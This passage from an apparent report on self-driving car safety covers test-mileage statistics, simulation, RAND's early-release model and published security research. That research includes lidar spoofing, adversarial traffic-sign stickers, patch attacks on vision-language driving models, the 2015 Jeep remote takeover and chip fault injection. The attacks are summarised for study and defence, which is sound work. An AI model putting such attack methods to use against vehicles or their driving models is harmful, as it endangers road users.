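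For deaths, 271 million miles is close to the lower figure in RAND's table, 275 million, but that figure applies only if nobody dies during the test and the test roads match the benchmark. Koopman and Widen point out that Pennsylvania's death rate per mile is about five times as high on the most dangerous types of road as on the safest. A national average is therefore a poor benchmark for cars that work in a few cities. CleanTechnica's *why autonomous vehicles need billions of miles* (2025) urged caution about drawing conclusions on deaths when Waymo had driven 96 million miles. At the 2013 rate, human drivers would cover that distance without a death about 35 per cent of the time.

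### What simulation adds, and when to believe it

One reason to use simulation is the distance test cars would have to drive. Another is that it is hard to justify exposing the public to a car before there is reasonable assurance that it is safe, as Bloomfield and colleagues argue.

A simulator can test difficult situations without the miles of ordinary driving between them. Suppose a child runs out from behind a parked van once in every million miles, and the car hits the child in 2 of 10,000 simulated runs. Multiplying the frequency by the failure rate gives 0.02 collisions of this kind per 100 million miles. Real cars would have to drive 10 billion miles to encounter the situation 10,000 times. Adding up the collision rates for all the scenarios gives an estimate for driving as a whole.

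The estimate depends on three inputs, and any of them can be wrong. If the child appears ten times as often as assumed, the real rate of such collisions is ten times the estimate. If the simulated camera detects more than the real one, the count of 2 in 10,000 is too low. If the list omits a dangerous situation, the total leaves out the collisions it would cause.

Bloomfield and colleagues saw some of these problems in tests of an automated golf cart. They first ran its software on a virtual road. The lidar simulation was too slow, so they used only a narrow forward section of the lidar's view. Even on a powerful computer, the simulator fell about three seconds behind every minute, and the delays varied from one run to the next. The tests were therefore not repeatable, which made it hard to tell whether a different result came from a change in the cart's software or from the simulator.

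They then ran the real cart on rollers in a laboratory and placed printed panels and other obstacles in front of it. Three problems appeared that the virtual tests had missed:

- The vision software often failed to recognise a picture of a car, and in many cases classified the whole panel as a bed.
- After a single brake command, the cart could not accelerate again until it had come to a complete stop.
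- The lidar failed to detect, or misjudged the distance to, an obstacle in the camera's blind spot.

The laboratory setup was partly to blame for the first problem, because the panel had a lot of white space around the printed car. The second was a real weakness in the cart, because one mistaken command could make it stop for no reason. Virtual testing had focused on the control software and relied on the assumption that the purchased equipment around it would behave as expected.

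A simulation can be trusted when its sensor data and timing match those of the real hardware, when repeated runs agree, and when it correctly predicts the results of physical tests that the developers did not use to tune it. The choice of scenarios matters just as much. Bloomfield and colleagues drew theirs from the design specification and from a safety analysis of failures, performance limits and misuse. Road trials are still needed to find situations that neither source covers.

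### Why safe miles are weak evidence about attacks

The formula for test miles assumes that each mile is an independent random sample of the same driving conditions. An attacker can violate this assumption by deliberately causing a situation that is tolerable only because it is rare.

Some conditions are so rare that normal driving is unlikely ever to produce them. A message on a standard CAN bus can carry 8 bytes of data, which allows about 18 billion billion values. Suppose a flaw in the brake controller is triggered by only one of them. If a million cars each received 1,000 random messages a second, they would trigger the flaw about once in 585 years, but an attacker who has studied the controller could trigger it with one message.

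A clean record may also mean that nobody tried. The number of successful attacks is the number of attempts multiplied by the chance that each succeeds. If nobody attempted an attack during 275 million miles of testing, that chance is still unknown. Attackers' interest may grow with the fleet, since a hundred test cars offer an extortionist much less than a million cars in daily use.

Miles are also the wrong unit for measuring the risk of an attack that affects every car at once. A million cars running the same software for one year provide a great deal of driving experience, but only one year's evidence about whether someone will attack the whole fleet. The rule of three applies to years as well as miles. Showing with 95 per cent confidence that the annual chance of such an attack is below 1 per cent would take about 300 years without one. Ten years without an attack would only rule out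 an annual chance above about 26 per cent. Even these figures are optimistic, because they assume that attackers' skills and motives stay the same.

Koopman and Widen warn that accidental failures could also invalidate forecasts that assume failures are random and independent. They mention power cuts that disable traffic signals, overloaded mobile networks and faulty software updates, any of which could affect hundreds of cars together.

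### How evidence expires

Test miles are evidence about the software version that drove them, and Koopman and Widen identify combining miles across several software upgrades as an unsolved problem. If a fleet drives 10 million miles a month, receives a new version every month, and restarts the count with each update, no version is driven more than 10 million miles. Even with no deaths, those miles would show only that the death rate is below 30 per 100 million miles, about 27 times the rate for human drivers in 2013.

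How many of the old test miles still count after an update should depend on what the update changes. A new map icon has no effect on braking, so it shouldn't restart the count, but keeping all the old miles is too lenient if the update replaces the software that recognises pedestrians. Engineers can check an update's effects by running old scenarios on the new version, a practice called regression testing. But as the golf cart experiment shows, comparing two versions proves little if the simulator gives different results for the same software.

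Evidence about security can become outdated even if the car doesn't change. Publishing an attack reduces the skill and time that the next attacker needs, both of which count in the ISO/SAE 21434 points method. Better tools can do the same before anything is published. If an AI tool cut the first attacker's six months to a week and changed nothing else, the total would fall from 27 points to 11, which is low enough to rate as high feasibility.

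Safety and security then conflict, because the evidence from past driving is strongest if the manufacturer leaves the software alone, but a newly discovered flaw calls for a quick update. Testing the update at length leaves every car exposed in the meantime, while rushing it may introduce a fault into every car at once. A validation certificate issued on a single date cannot resolve this conflict, since what matters after release is how quickly the manufacturer can produce new evidence about a changed car.

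### The case against waiting

If test driving cannot prove safety in advance, a rule that demands proof may keep the cars off the road indefinitely. *Machine Ethics and Automated Vehicles* (2020) describes a version of this worry as perhaps the strongest argument against research into the ethics of these vehicles. The argument is that anything that slows automation indirectly harms the people who die before it arrives.

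*The Enemy of Good*, a 2017 RAND report by Nidhi Kalra and David Groves, put numbers on the argument. It compared a policy of allowing automated cars on sale when they are 10 per cent safer than the average human driver with policies of waiting until they are 75 or 90 per cent safer. The model behind it, as Kalra and Groves (2017), in *RAND Model of Automated Vehicle Safety (MAVS)*, explain, estimates annual deaths with and without automated cars. Its inputs include:

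- growth in travel, and the effect of automated cars on how much people travel
- improvements in the safety of conventional cars
- how soon and how widely people adopt automated cars
- how safe automated cars are at first, how fast they improve, and whether older ones can receive the improvements.

The model does not predict any of these. A user supplies the assumptions, and the model works out their consequences. Kalra and Groves ran 500 combinations. RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017) sets out two of the resulting futures:

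| | Early release | Late release |
|---|---|---|
| Year of introduction | 2020 | 2040 |
| Safety at introduction, compared with human drivers | 10 per cent better | Nearly perfect |
| Later improvement | About 90 per cent better by 2035 | Little left to gain |
| Time to reach 80 per cent of miles driven | 40 years | 30 years |
| Lives saved by 2070 | 1.1 million | 580,000 |

Early release saved 520,000 more lives in this comparison, even though people adopted the later cars faster. In the short term, it saved more lives in most of the 500 futures. In the long term, waiting never saved more lives than early release. It saved about as many only when the cars improved quickly without widespread use, which Kalra and Groves considered implausible.

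The result depends heavily on the assumption that automated cars improve by encountering varied roads, weather and traffic, so a large fleet improves faster than a small one. If developers could learn as much from simulation, early release would lose part of its advantage. The result also depends on the 20-year gap, which came from the choice of scenario. RAND disclosed that Kalra's husband was co-founder and president of Nuro, a self-driving vehicle company, and stated that neither he nor his employers had influenced the work. Readers can inspect the assumptions and judge the result without relying on that assurance.

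RAND had earlier estimated that it would take about 51 billion miles of test driving, more than anyone could have done, to confirm that a car was 10 per cent safer in terms of deaths. It also acknowledged that there was no accepted way to tell when a car had reached a given level of safety. A regulator following the early-release policy would therefore have to rely on a prediction, and if the prediction were wrong, people could die as a result in the first years.

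Koopman and Widen object to using total deaths as the measure. A policy could save many car occupants while killing more pedestrians, or expose today's road users to extra danger for the benefit of future ones. They add that some of the apparent benefit may come from features such as automatic emergency braking, which carmakers could also fit to conventional cars. If so, delaying automation would cause fewer deaths than the model estimates. They also cite a survey in which people tolerated automated cars that were four to five times as safe as human drivers, but broad acceptance required a hundredfold improvement.

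These replies weaken the case for releasing cars at the first sign of an advantage, but if a car is much safer than human drivers, every year without it still means avoidable deaths. A regulator who ignores those deaths is treating the deaths the car might cause as more important than the ones it would prevent.

### Adding a fleet-wide attack

*The Enemy of Good* compares road deaths. RAND lists cybersecurity among other issues that will affect when self-driving cars enter the market. Canadian Underwriter's *Introducing autonomous vehicles sooner could save “hundreds of thousands” of lives* (2017) reports that the researchers acknowledged that cyberattacks remain a hazard. Would a single attack on the whole fleet change the result?

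Deaths directly caused by a cyberattack probably would not cancel the lives saved by releasing self-driving vehicles early. Early release adds 20 years in which an attack could happen. If the annual chance is 1 per cent, the expected number of attacks in that time is 0.2, so each attack would have to kill 2.6 million people to cancel a gain of 520,000 lives. At 10 per cent, each would have to kill 260,000. An attack that killed 10,000 people would be a national catastrophe, but at 1 per cent a year it would reduce the expected gain by only 2,000 lives.

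The public reaction is a more serious threat to the result. Kalra warned that a backlash after a crash by even a relatively safe car could halt the industry, with potentially the greatest loss of life over time. A fleet-wide attack would be a much stronger reason for a backlash. If that backlash permanently ended automated driving before the cars had saved many lives, early release would lose nearly all of the 1.1 million lives it would otherwise save. Early release would still save more lives on average than the 20-year wait if the chance of this happening were below about 47 per cent.

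So the finding survives against a policy of waiting two decades for near-perfection. It is much less decisive against a short delay to fix security. Dividing 520,000 lives by 20 years gives an average cost of 26,000 lives per year of delay, or 52,000 for two years. That is about 5 per cent of 1.1 million. A two-year delay would therefore be worthwhile if it lowered the chance of a permanent halt by more than about 5 percentage points. (The real cost of delay would not be spread so evenly, and nobody sold the car that the scenario introduces in 2020, so these figures only show the shape of the trade-off.)

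The disagreement is about how much risk a short delay would remove. On these numbers, security alone cannot justify a twenty-year delay. It might justify a two-year delay, but only if the manufacturer uses the time for work that makes a shared attack less likely, and much of that work could be done during development without any delay. Ordinary traffic does not prepare a car to resist an intruder, so the argument that fleets learn by driving has little bearing here.

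### Releasing the cars in stages

According to Canadian Underwriter, Kalra and Groves's report suggests that releasing cars as soon as they are better than average may be too permissive for a public that expects more of machines, and that a middle ground may save the most lives. Kalra and Paddock had already proposed pilot studies before widespread use, with developers, insurers, government and consumers sharing liability. They also wanted adaptable rules, with review boards examining evidence from the pilots on a set schedule and regulators adjusting the requirements.

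Under staged release, a regulator might allow 100 cars in one city, then 1,000, then 10,000, expanding the fleet only when it meets the conditions for the next stage. Regulators can answer a harder question at each stage. At RAND's assumed speed and hours, 100 cars cover 3.9 million miles in about two months, which is enough for a first check on injuries if none occur. A thousand cars reach 275 million miles in about 15 months, and 10,000 cars do so in less than seven weeks. The larger fleet provides evidence about deaths that a small trial could not, and the public gets some of the benefit in the meantime.

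The cap also limits the damage from a shared flaw. An attack that stops a tenth of the fleet would stop 10 cars at the first stage and 1,000 at the third. This protection depends on keeping the fleet's systems separate from those of other fleets. If 100 driverless cars share a back end with a million connected cars, an intruder in that back end may be able to reach all of them, regardless of the cap.

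A first stage with no attacks is poor evidence that the cars are ready for the next one, because attackers may not have bothered with so few cars. Before the fleet grows, skilled testers must therefore try to break in, and the operator must prove that it can detect an intrusion and repair the flaw quickly. Mileage can provide evidence about crash risk, but it cannot replace either of these requirements.

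Staging exposes residents of the pilot city to a risk that later users avoid, the kind of transfer that Koopman and Widen criticise. It also leads to avoidable deaths if a cap stays in place after the evidence has come in and the cars are safer than the drivers they would replace. Regulators can limit this delay by setting the conditions and review dates before the trial begins, so that an operator that meets the conditions does not have to wait for a new debate about what counts as safe enough.

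## Experiments on sensors, on-board computers and whole vehicles

Researchers have attacked cars under controlled conditions since at least 2010. Some experiments mislead the sensors, while others send commands across the internal network or extract secrets from the chips. These experiments reveal weaknesses that ordinary driving would almost never expose. It is harder to judge how well a result applies to cars, distances and speeds other than those tested.

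### Hiding a pedestrian from lidar

A lidar measures distance by timing the return of its laser pulses. An attacker with a stronger laser can overwrite the returns to add an object that does not exist or remove a real one from the data.

In *On the Realism of LiDAR Spoofing Attacks against Autonomous Driving Vehicle*, Sato, Suzuki and colleagues surveyed earlier physical experiments and found none at more than 5 km/h or from more than 15 metres away. At the NDSS security conference in February 2025, they presented attacks on a lidar moving at 60 km/h, starting from 110 metres away.

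On a private road, the researchers placed a laser device 2 metres from the lane and a pedestrian 10 metres from the device. A car with a lidar on its roof drove towards them at six speeds, four times at each, while the device kept its aim automatically. The researchers ran detection software on the lidar data and counted how often it missed the pedestrian. The laser device's parts cost about $2,300, and the laboratory equipment that ran it cost another $11,400.

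They tested two lidars in this way. One of them varies the interval between its pulses to recognise its own returns, a feature manufacturers introduced to stop lidars from interfering with one another. Defeating this check required a more elaborate attack that used some knowledge of how the sensor scans. The table gives the success rates at 60 km/h and how often the software missed the pedestrian without an attack.

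| Distance to pedestrian | No pulse check: attack succeeded | No pulse check: missed anyway | Pulse check: attack succeeded | Pulse check: missed anyway |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60–70 m | 100% | 24% | 100% | 0% |
| 50–60 m | 100% | 6% | 100% | 0% |
| 40–50 m | 100% | 11% | 100% | 30% |
| 30–40 m | 100% | 0% | 87% | 47% |
| 20–30 m | 96% | 0% | 50% | 51% |
| 10–20 m | 85% | 0% | 72% | 50% |
| 0–10 m | 85% | 50% | 27% | 68% |

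The attack on the lidar without the pulse check worked at least 96 per cent of the time until the car was 20 metres from the pedestrian. A car travelling at 60 km/h takes three seconds to go from 70 to 20 metres away. Its braking distance is also 20 metres, excluding reaction time, so a car that first detects a pedestrian at that distance probably cannot stop in time.

Against the lidar with the pulse check, the attack clearly worked beyond 40 metres, where it hid the pedestrian every time. Between 20 and 30 metres it appeared to succeed in half the cases, but the software missed the pedestrian just as often without it, so the misses at that range reflect the detection software more than the attack.

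Driving software did not control the car in these runs either. To test an attack on a vehicle under software control, Sato and colleagues used a small research vehicle with an older lidar, running the open-source driving system Autoware. The vehicle stopped 7 metres short of an inflatable mock car when there was no attack, but drove into it at 5 km/h when there was one. In a separate test at 15 km/h, the vehicle stopped for a wall that existed only in the lidar data and did not move again until the attack ended. Sato and colleagues think a crash at higher speed is very likely feasible, but their test track was too limited to try it. They did not test robotaxis, which may have their own defences. Before publishing, they warned companies that use lidar in Level 3 and Level 4 vehicles.

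A robotaxi also has cameras and radar, which would have to miss the pedestrian too for the attack to work. The researchers consider this protection far from sufficient because other experiments have fooled those sensors as well. But fooling several kinds of sensor on one moving car about the same object at the same time is much harder, and the researchers did not attempt it.

The removal attack leaves a scatter of random points, so another possible defence is for software to recognise this pattern as jamming and slow the car down. *From Lab to Road* (Suzuki, Sato and colleagues, 2025) covers both the attack and its detection. But defending against laser attacks might not be enough, because *PhantomLiDAR* (2025) describes a way to disturb a lidar's internal electronics with electromagnetic signals, even in devices that have undergone strict interference testing.

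### Moving the car on its own map

A satellite receiver calculates its position from faint timing signals, which a nearby transmitter can imitate. According to *Deep Learning-Based Autonomous Driving Systems* (2021), a survey of attacks and defences, the false signals would likely make a vehicle leave its planned route.

Besides using satellite positioning, many self-driving cars find their position by matching the lidar's view of the surroundings against a stored map. In principle, this exposes a false satellite position. *SLAMSpoof* (2025) reports an attack on the map matching. The researchers identified places where the matching was most fragile, sent false returns to a robot's lidar there, and displaced its estimated position during a long run. They describe this as the first real-world demonstration of its kind. Even a small error can matter, because a car usually has less than a metre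 between its side and the lane markings.

The experiment shows that map matching, like satellite positioning, is open to attack. But it used a robot on a test route, which is very different from a production car that also tracks its own wheels and motion. An attacker trying to defeat both satellite positioning and map matching would also have to make the two position errors agree.

### Altered signs on research models and on cars for sale

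Attacks on traffic signs can use a printed pattern, with no electronics at the roadside. The pattern looks like graffiti or wear to a person but makes recognition software miss a sign or detect one that is not there. *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) reports that altered speed-limit signs consistently fooled a commercial system in real driving conditions. Most other experiments used research models, and it was unclear how many cars on sale shared the weakness.

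Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, tested four popular car models from 2023 and 2024. They reproduced three published attacks that hide signs, and generated the attack patterns on two publicly available recognition models because the carmakers' software is secret. Two of the cars recognised stop signs and three recognised speed-limit signs, which gave 30 combinations of car, sign, attack and recognition model. They drove towards the altered sign three times for each combination, at 5 miles per hour on an empty rooftop car park in sunshine.

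The attack failed every time in 28 of the 30 combinations and succeeded every time in the other two, both against the stop-sign function of the same car. The overall success rate was 6.67 per cent, compared with an average of 51.6 per cent when the original researchers transferred their attacks between research models. One of the three attacks had fooled an unnamed commercial car in its original study but failed against all four cars here. Another had transferred between research models less than 20 per cent of the time, but was one of the two that fooled a car every time.

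Part of the explanation may be that many products store what they detect. Wang, Xie and colleagues showed each car a sign for between one and three seconds, hid it for up to a minute, and then drove past the spot. Three of the four cars still registered the sign. A sticker therefore has to hide the sign whenever the camera might detect it, because a single detection is enough for the car to store it.

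Suppose a sticker hides a stop sign in 90 per cent of single images, and a car has ten independent chances to detect the sign. The chance that the sticker works all ten times is only 35 per cent. Storing detections helps an attacker who wants to create a false sign. If the false sign registers only 10 per cent of the time, the chance that it registers at least once in ten chances is 65 per cent. Successive camera images are not independent, so the true figures would differ. When Wang, Xie and colleagues re-scored earlier hiding attacks in this stricter way, some with success rates of 50 to 90 per cent fell to 6.6 per cent or less.

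However, stored detections cannot be the whole explanation. The car fooled by two attacks stores signs, and the only car that does not store them resisted every attack. Differences in the recognition software, which outsiders cannot inspect, must also matter.

The experiment is also less reassuring than its average suggests. Even if an attack failed in all three runs, its true success rate for that combination could still be as high as about 63 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. A car takes about 22 seconds to cover the last 50 metres to a sign at 5 miles per hour but less than five seconds at 25 miles per hour, so at the higher speed it may have fewer chances to read the sign correctly despite the sticker. The researchers estimate that their results represent at least a third of the American cars sold in 2023 with sign recognition, but that figure counts every car sold by five brands,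 and they tested only one model from each of four. They judged success by whether the sign appeared on the dashboard display, so the result does not show what a car would do if its software also decided when to stop.

### Driving software built on vision-language models

Some newer driving systems use a vision-language model, a neural network that takes in both images and text. It can describe a traffic scene in words, choose an action and explain the choice. These systems are attractive because they could cope better with unusual scenes and people could ask them questions.

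Researchers are now repeating the sign and sticker experiments on these systems. *Comparative Analysis of Patch Attack on VLM-Based Autonomous Driving Architectures* (2026) sets out a common test for open-source, camera-only systems that drive in CARLA, a widely used simulator. In this test, the attacker must use physically realistic patterns and cannot look inside the model. *Understanding Adversarial Transferability in Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving* (2026) examines whether a pattern made for one design also misleads another. *Transferable Spatial Temporal Coherence Adversarial Attack on Black-Box Vision Language Models* (October 2026) concerns an attack intended to do this.

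Transfer matters because an attacker rarely has access to a carmaker's own model and so must usually develop an attack on a different one. If many carmakers adapt the same few public models, one printed pattern could work on several brands. This can't be assumed, however, since most of the traffic-sign attacks that transferred between research models failed on commercial products. Attacks on vision-language driving have been tested on open-source systems in a simulator, which puts this research at about the stage sign-recognition research had reached before anyone tested a range of production cars.

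If a pattern causes the model to misread the scene, its written explanation will probably rest on the same misreading, so it does not give the car an independent check. The explanation may still be useful to an engineer reviewing a crash.

### From a cable to the mobile network

The first experiments on whole vehicles targeted the internal network. In 2010 Karl Koscher and other university researchers published *Experimental Security Analysis of a Modern Automobile*, and from then on several teams showed that messages injected into a car's CAN bus could affect its physical systems. Critics replied that an attacker would need close physical access, and someone sitting in the car could do harm in simpler ways.

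Stephen Checkoway and colleagues answered part of this objection a year later in *Comprehensive Experimental Analyses of Automotive Attack Surfaces*. According to CERT/CC, which coordinates the disclosure of security flaws in the United States, their experiments succeeded in taking remote control of a car's physical functions. The objection persisted. In *Adventures In Automotive Networks And Control Units*, Valasek and Miller (2013) assumed remote entry was possible and studied what an attacker could do next. On two different cars, they could control steering, braking, acceleration and the display in some circumstances.

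In *Remote Exploitation of an Unaltered Passenger Vehicle*, the same pair, Valasek and Miller (2015), remotely took control of some physical functions of a 2014 Jeep Cherokee without having touched it beforehand.

The Jeep's infotainment system, Uconnect, was not isolated from other devices on the Sprint mobile network, so an attacker with access to that network could reach its services without being near the car. Uconnect was also not effectively isolated from the ECUs for the transmission and brakes, so it could send them commands, although it had no legitimate reason to.

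The pair's control over the Jeep depended on its speed. Andy Greenberg, a journalist for Wired, was driving at about 70 miles per hour on a motorway when they cut the transmission and the accelerator stopped working. Scientific American's *Recall Shows That a Hack Attack on Car Controls Is a Credible Threat* recounts that they later disabled the brakes at low speed, and the Jeep ended up in a ditch. At the time, they could turn the steering wheel only when the car was in reverse. Such limits come from safety engineering. CERT/CC noted that the manufacturer's safety systems mitigated the attack without completely preventing it, and that serious or fatal injury was still possible.

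On the day the Wired article appeared, Autoblog (2015) reported that a software update was available for the Cherokee and several other models, including Ram pickups and the Dodge Durango. Owners had to install it themselves or visit a dealer. Within days Fiat Chrysler recalled 1.4 million vehicles, and eWeek's *Researchers Demo How They Hacked a Jeep Remotely* (2015) attributes the recall directly to the demonstration. Because each car had to be updated separately, 140,000 would have kept a publicly known flaw if one owner in ten had ignored the notice.

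The demonstration was only part of the reason for the recall, as the US Department of Transportation was already in dispute with the company over its handling of 23 earlier recalls, covering more than 11 million vehicles. Even so, the case supports giving cybersecurity the same weight as functional safety, because a flaw that had caused no known accident led to a recall, just as a faulty brake part would. A manufacturer could also have found the flaw before sale by asking what an intruder in the infotainment unit could reach.

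Ten years later, not all carmakers had applied this lesson. According to CyberInsider's *Nissan Leaf remotely hacked via Bluetooth and DNS attack*, researchers reached the steering of a 2020 Nissan Leaf over the internet, partly because the gateway between its networks did not filter messages strictly enough.

### Faults forced on a chip

In a hardware attack called fault injection, an attacker briefly disturbs a chip's power supply or exposes the chip to an electromagnetic pulse to cause an error at a critical moment. If the error occurs while the chip is checking whether software carries the manufacturer's signature, the chip may run software it should reject.

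In 2023 researchers at TU Berlin attacked Tesla's infotainment computer with a voltage fault. Just Auto's *German students hack into a Tesla Model 3* reports that the attack required physical access and yielded contacts, calendar entries, places the car had visited, and the key the car uses to identify itself to Tesla's network. It could also temporarily switch on features that owners normally pay for.

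In December of that year they described the same kind of attack on the computer that runs Tesla's Autopilot. According to Keysight (2024), which sells security-testing equipment, they used a unit from a recent car. *Back in the Driver's Seat*, the Chaos Computer Club's (CCC) summary of their talk at its annual congress, says that they gained full control of the computer and extracted code, user data and a key unique to that unit. One of their aims was to give crash investigators access to camera recordings and other sensor data.

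In *Glitching AP4*, Kühnapfel, Werling and colleagues found the attack "mostly the same" on Hardware 4, the next generation of the computer, which Tesla introduced in 2023. It had no new protection against the attack, though they had to remove more components from the board. On the one chip they measured, 292 of 60,083 attempts succeeded, or about one in 206. Because the equipment made 33 attempts a second, it succeeded about every six seconds on average. Some of the chip's most deeply stored keys appeared to remain safe. The team later published *Three Glitches to Rule One Car* (2025), on fault injection in a connected electric car.

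Katze (2025), in *Making the Magic Leap past NVIDIA's secure bootchain*, found a flaw in the permanent start-up code of an Nvidia chip and demonstrated that it can also be exploited on older Autopilot computers (hardware 2 and 2.5). Because that code is part of the chip, a manufacturer cannot correct it with an over-the-air update. Plaskett and Hudson (2025), in *Technical Advisory*, describe a flaw in the software of Tesla's cellular unit that gave full control of the unit. Exploiting it also required physical access, but the flaw affected only versions before 2025.14.

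Pozzobon et al. (2023) showed that the problem extends beyond Tesla by using electromagnetic faults to run their own code on gateway computers from Volkswagen and BMW. They did not modify the hardware, and randomly chosen settings were enough to succeed in a reasonable time. They concluded that the car industry's usual process for secure updates needs revision. A Mercedes-Benz immobiliser, the device that keeps a car from starting without its key, was more resistant. TROOPERS's *Happy Little Accidents* describes a partial breakthrough against its chip, which monitors its own voltage and clock and protects its memory. So better design can reduce vulnerability to fault injection, at some cost, and testing can distinguish a resistant chip from one that only has a signature check.

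### What physical access does and does not imply

The attack in the TU Berlin experiments requires someone to open the on-board computer and solder, so it will not stop a thousand cars on a motorway. It adds almost nothing to a commuter's daily risk, and to that extent a low feasibility score is fair.

Mechanics, rental customers, buyers of scrapped parts and owners all have physical access, not just burglars. In October 2026 police in Seoul identified 80 Tesla owners suspected of activating Full Self-Driving, a driver-assistance feature despite its name, on cars not cleared for it. According to Tom's Hardware's *South Korea clamps down on Tesla drivers*, officers confiscated 21 devices that reportedly connect to the internal network and bypass a regional software lock. Some suspects had bought theirs from Europe or China. Police referred the owners to prosecutors, according to IT之家's *80名特斯拉韩国车主因非法破解激活FSD而被移送检方，查扣21台设备*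 (2026). These cars were on the road with a driving function that the authorities had not accepted for them, even though no stranger had attacked them. Type approval assumes that a car keeps the configuration the authority examined, so the threat analysis should include the owner.

Physical access to one car can also reveal how others work, even when each has its own key, as the Autopilot computers do. Many cars share the same program code, and someone who reads it may find a flaw that works over the mobile network. Kühnapfel and colleagues point out that their access threatens the secrecy of the neural network's weights, the numbers it learned in training, and would help outsiders study how to deceive the network. Most of the sign attacks failed on commercial cars when researchers had to practise on substitute models, but an attacker with the carmaker's actual model could practise on that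 instead.

Not every physical attack can be turned into a remote one. An attacker still has to find a remote way in, as Valasek and Miller did in 2015, and a car with well-separated networks may not have one. But critics who dismissed the CAN bus experiments because they began with a cable considered only the attacks known that year.

### From a laboratory success to a risk on the road

A single successful experiment disproves a claim that something cannot happen. This is why the Jeep demonstration, which used an ordinary, unaltered car, mattered so much. Such an experiment does not show how often the same thing would happen in practice, because the researchers chose the target and removed obstacles they were not studying.

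Several conditions must hold before a corrupted sensor reading causes a crash. *SoK* (2025), a review of sensor attacks, lists those for removing an object from lidar data. The car must rely mainly on lidar when it combines its sensors, the attacker must keep the object hidden almost continuously, and the target must be close and moving. The planning software must then make the wrong decision. Suppose that an attack hides a pedestrian 96 per cent of the time, that the other sensors also miss the pedestrian in a tenth of those cases, and that the car fails to notice the jamming and slow down in half of the cases where all the sensors miss. The chance of a collision per attempt is then 0.96 × 0.1 × 0.5, or about 5 per cent. Only the 96 per cent comes from an experiment. The other two figures are invented, and they reduce the result from 96 to about 5 per cent. Developers could measure them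 on their own cars.

The number of attempts is unknown as well. A person who wants to hurt someone in a car can throw a rock from a bridge, which is cheaper than a laser that tracks its target. Sato and colleagues reply that a lidar attack targets the technology itself and might appeal to someone who wants to discredit it. That is a plausible guess about motives, but their experiment cannot test it. A roadside laser or a sticker affects only the cars that pass it, so the argument about a million cars failing at once applies much more to the Jeep's open network service than to any of the sensor attacks.

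Failed attacks should be interpreted with the same caution. The 28 combinations that left the cars' sign recognition intact used published attacks that researchers had developed on other models. A determined attacker would change the pattern and try again. A car's resistance to a published list of attacks is therefore weak evidence for approval unless skilled testers were also free to adapt the attacks to that car and try them on the finished vehicle at the speeds it will drive.

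## Security flaws found in cars already on sale

Most of the 649 flaws that Wang and colleagues confirmed came from Chinese hacking contests, which let skilled testers adapt their attacks to cars already on sale. Other researchers have counted flaws from public reports, and a few have broken into carmakers' servers and described what went wrong. The counts show which mistakes are common, but the detailed cases are better evidence about whether testing before sale would have caught them.

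### What the contests found

Each contest lasted about 15 days and covered six models. The 48 models came from 19 manufacturers, including BMW, Tesla and Audi. In the first phase, each team received a car and its phone app but no technical documents. In the second, the team had to repeat its attack on another car of the same model, without the owner's account or any other legitimate access.

Testing a second car rules out some false alarms. A tester may have unlocked the first car only because the app was already logged in, or because an earlier experiment had changed the car's settings. Unlocking the second car as well shows that a stranger's car has the same weakness.

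The organisers confirmed 592 of the 751 contest reports and 57 of the 139 that researchers submitted outside the contests. They rejected the rest as duplicates, as irrelevant, or because they could not reproduce them. Counting every report without checking it would have given a total 37 per cent higher than the number confirmed.

Back ends accounted for 37.8 per cent of the flaws and infotainment units for 32.0 per cent. Many of the mistakes were simple. Access control failed in 236 cases, including 135 in which a system let people in without permission and 75 that involved weak passwords. Some cars still used components with publicly known flaws for which fixes had existed since 2017. Wang and colleagues conclude that the industry's main problem is that it neglects basic security, not that it cannot stop advanced attacks.

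Experts and the person who submitted each flaw agreed on its rating, based on how easy an attack would be and how much damage it could do. They rated 55.2 per cent of the flaws as low risk, 34.1 per cent as medium and 9.3 per cent as high. Only nine flaws received the top rating, critical, mainly because they affected every car of a model or brand, or more than 300,000 vehicles. Four of the nine were in back ends and three in radio systems such as contactless keys.

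One flaw could have several consequences, so the shares below add up to more than 100 per cent:

| Possible consequence | Flaws | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Breach of personal or vehicle data | 546 | 84.1% |
| Control of vehicle functions | 247 | 38.1% |
| Ransomware | 176 | 27.1% |
| Damage to a system or loss of its function | 54 | 8.3% |
| Unauthorised unlocking | 15 | 2.3% |
| Driving accident | 10 | 1.5% |

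Wang and colleagues define the 38 per cent category as control of critical functions such as steering or braking, but 151 of its 247 flaws were in infotainment units and another 31 in phone apps. The totals imply that every flaw of one type in one location received the same label, so the figure does not show that each flaw could affect the steering or brakes. Of the narrower group of ten flaws linked to driving accidents, five let someone install unauthorised software on an ECU and five made the car accept false satellite positions. None of the ten was rated above medium risk.

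The same labels may understate the danger of back-end flaws. None of the 245 back-end flaws is labelled as a way to control or unlock a car, although the flaw in Kia's online systems allowed that.

They also found that Level 2 cars had 11.6 flaws each on average and Level 3 cars had 5.3, which they attribute to the more complex infotainment functions of Level 2 cars. But the contests included only six Level 3 cars, and teams probably found more flaws in the cars they spent longer on. There were no Level 4 cars, so the results don't apply directly to robotaxis. The participants reported no flaws in sensors, although other researchers have repeatedly fooled sensors in experiments. The participants were probably looking for other kinds of flaws.

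### Counts from public reports

Srijita Basu and four colleagues at the University of Gothenburg and Chalmers University of Technology studied 413 car software flaws that others had reported between 2022 and September 2024. They published the results in *Software Quality Journal* in September 2026. About 45 per cent of the flaws had a high severity rating, according to Nordqvist (2026) in *Connected-car security risks increasingly sit in apps and cloud services*.

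The main finding, Basu explains in *Cloudy View of Auto's Weak Spot* (gHale, 2026), is that the share of flaws in apps, websites and cloud services had nearly tripled compared with the previous decade. She was surprised by how basic some of the weaknesses were, such as passwords that nobody had changed since installation. These findings agree with the contest results, which came from a different method and mostly from different people. However, the rising share does not prove that back ends have become less secure, because it could also rise if researchers reported fewer flaws inside the car.

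The same study scanned 20 collections of automotive code and identified 827 vulnerable libraries (pieces of reusable software). A vulnerable library is a reason to investigate, but as Nordqvist points out, it does not establish that any particular car runs an exploitable version.

An earlier study by the same group, *An AUTOSAR-Aligned Architectural Study of Vulnerabilities in Automotive SoC Software* (Basu, Haraldsson and colleagues, 2025), examined software flaws in cars' systems-on-chip. A system-on-chip combines processors, graphics and radio links in one component, and several carmakers may use the same one. The researchers began with 1,113 reported flaws and kept the 180 for which they could read the program code.

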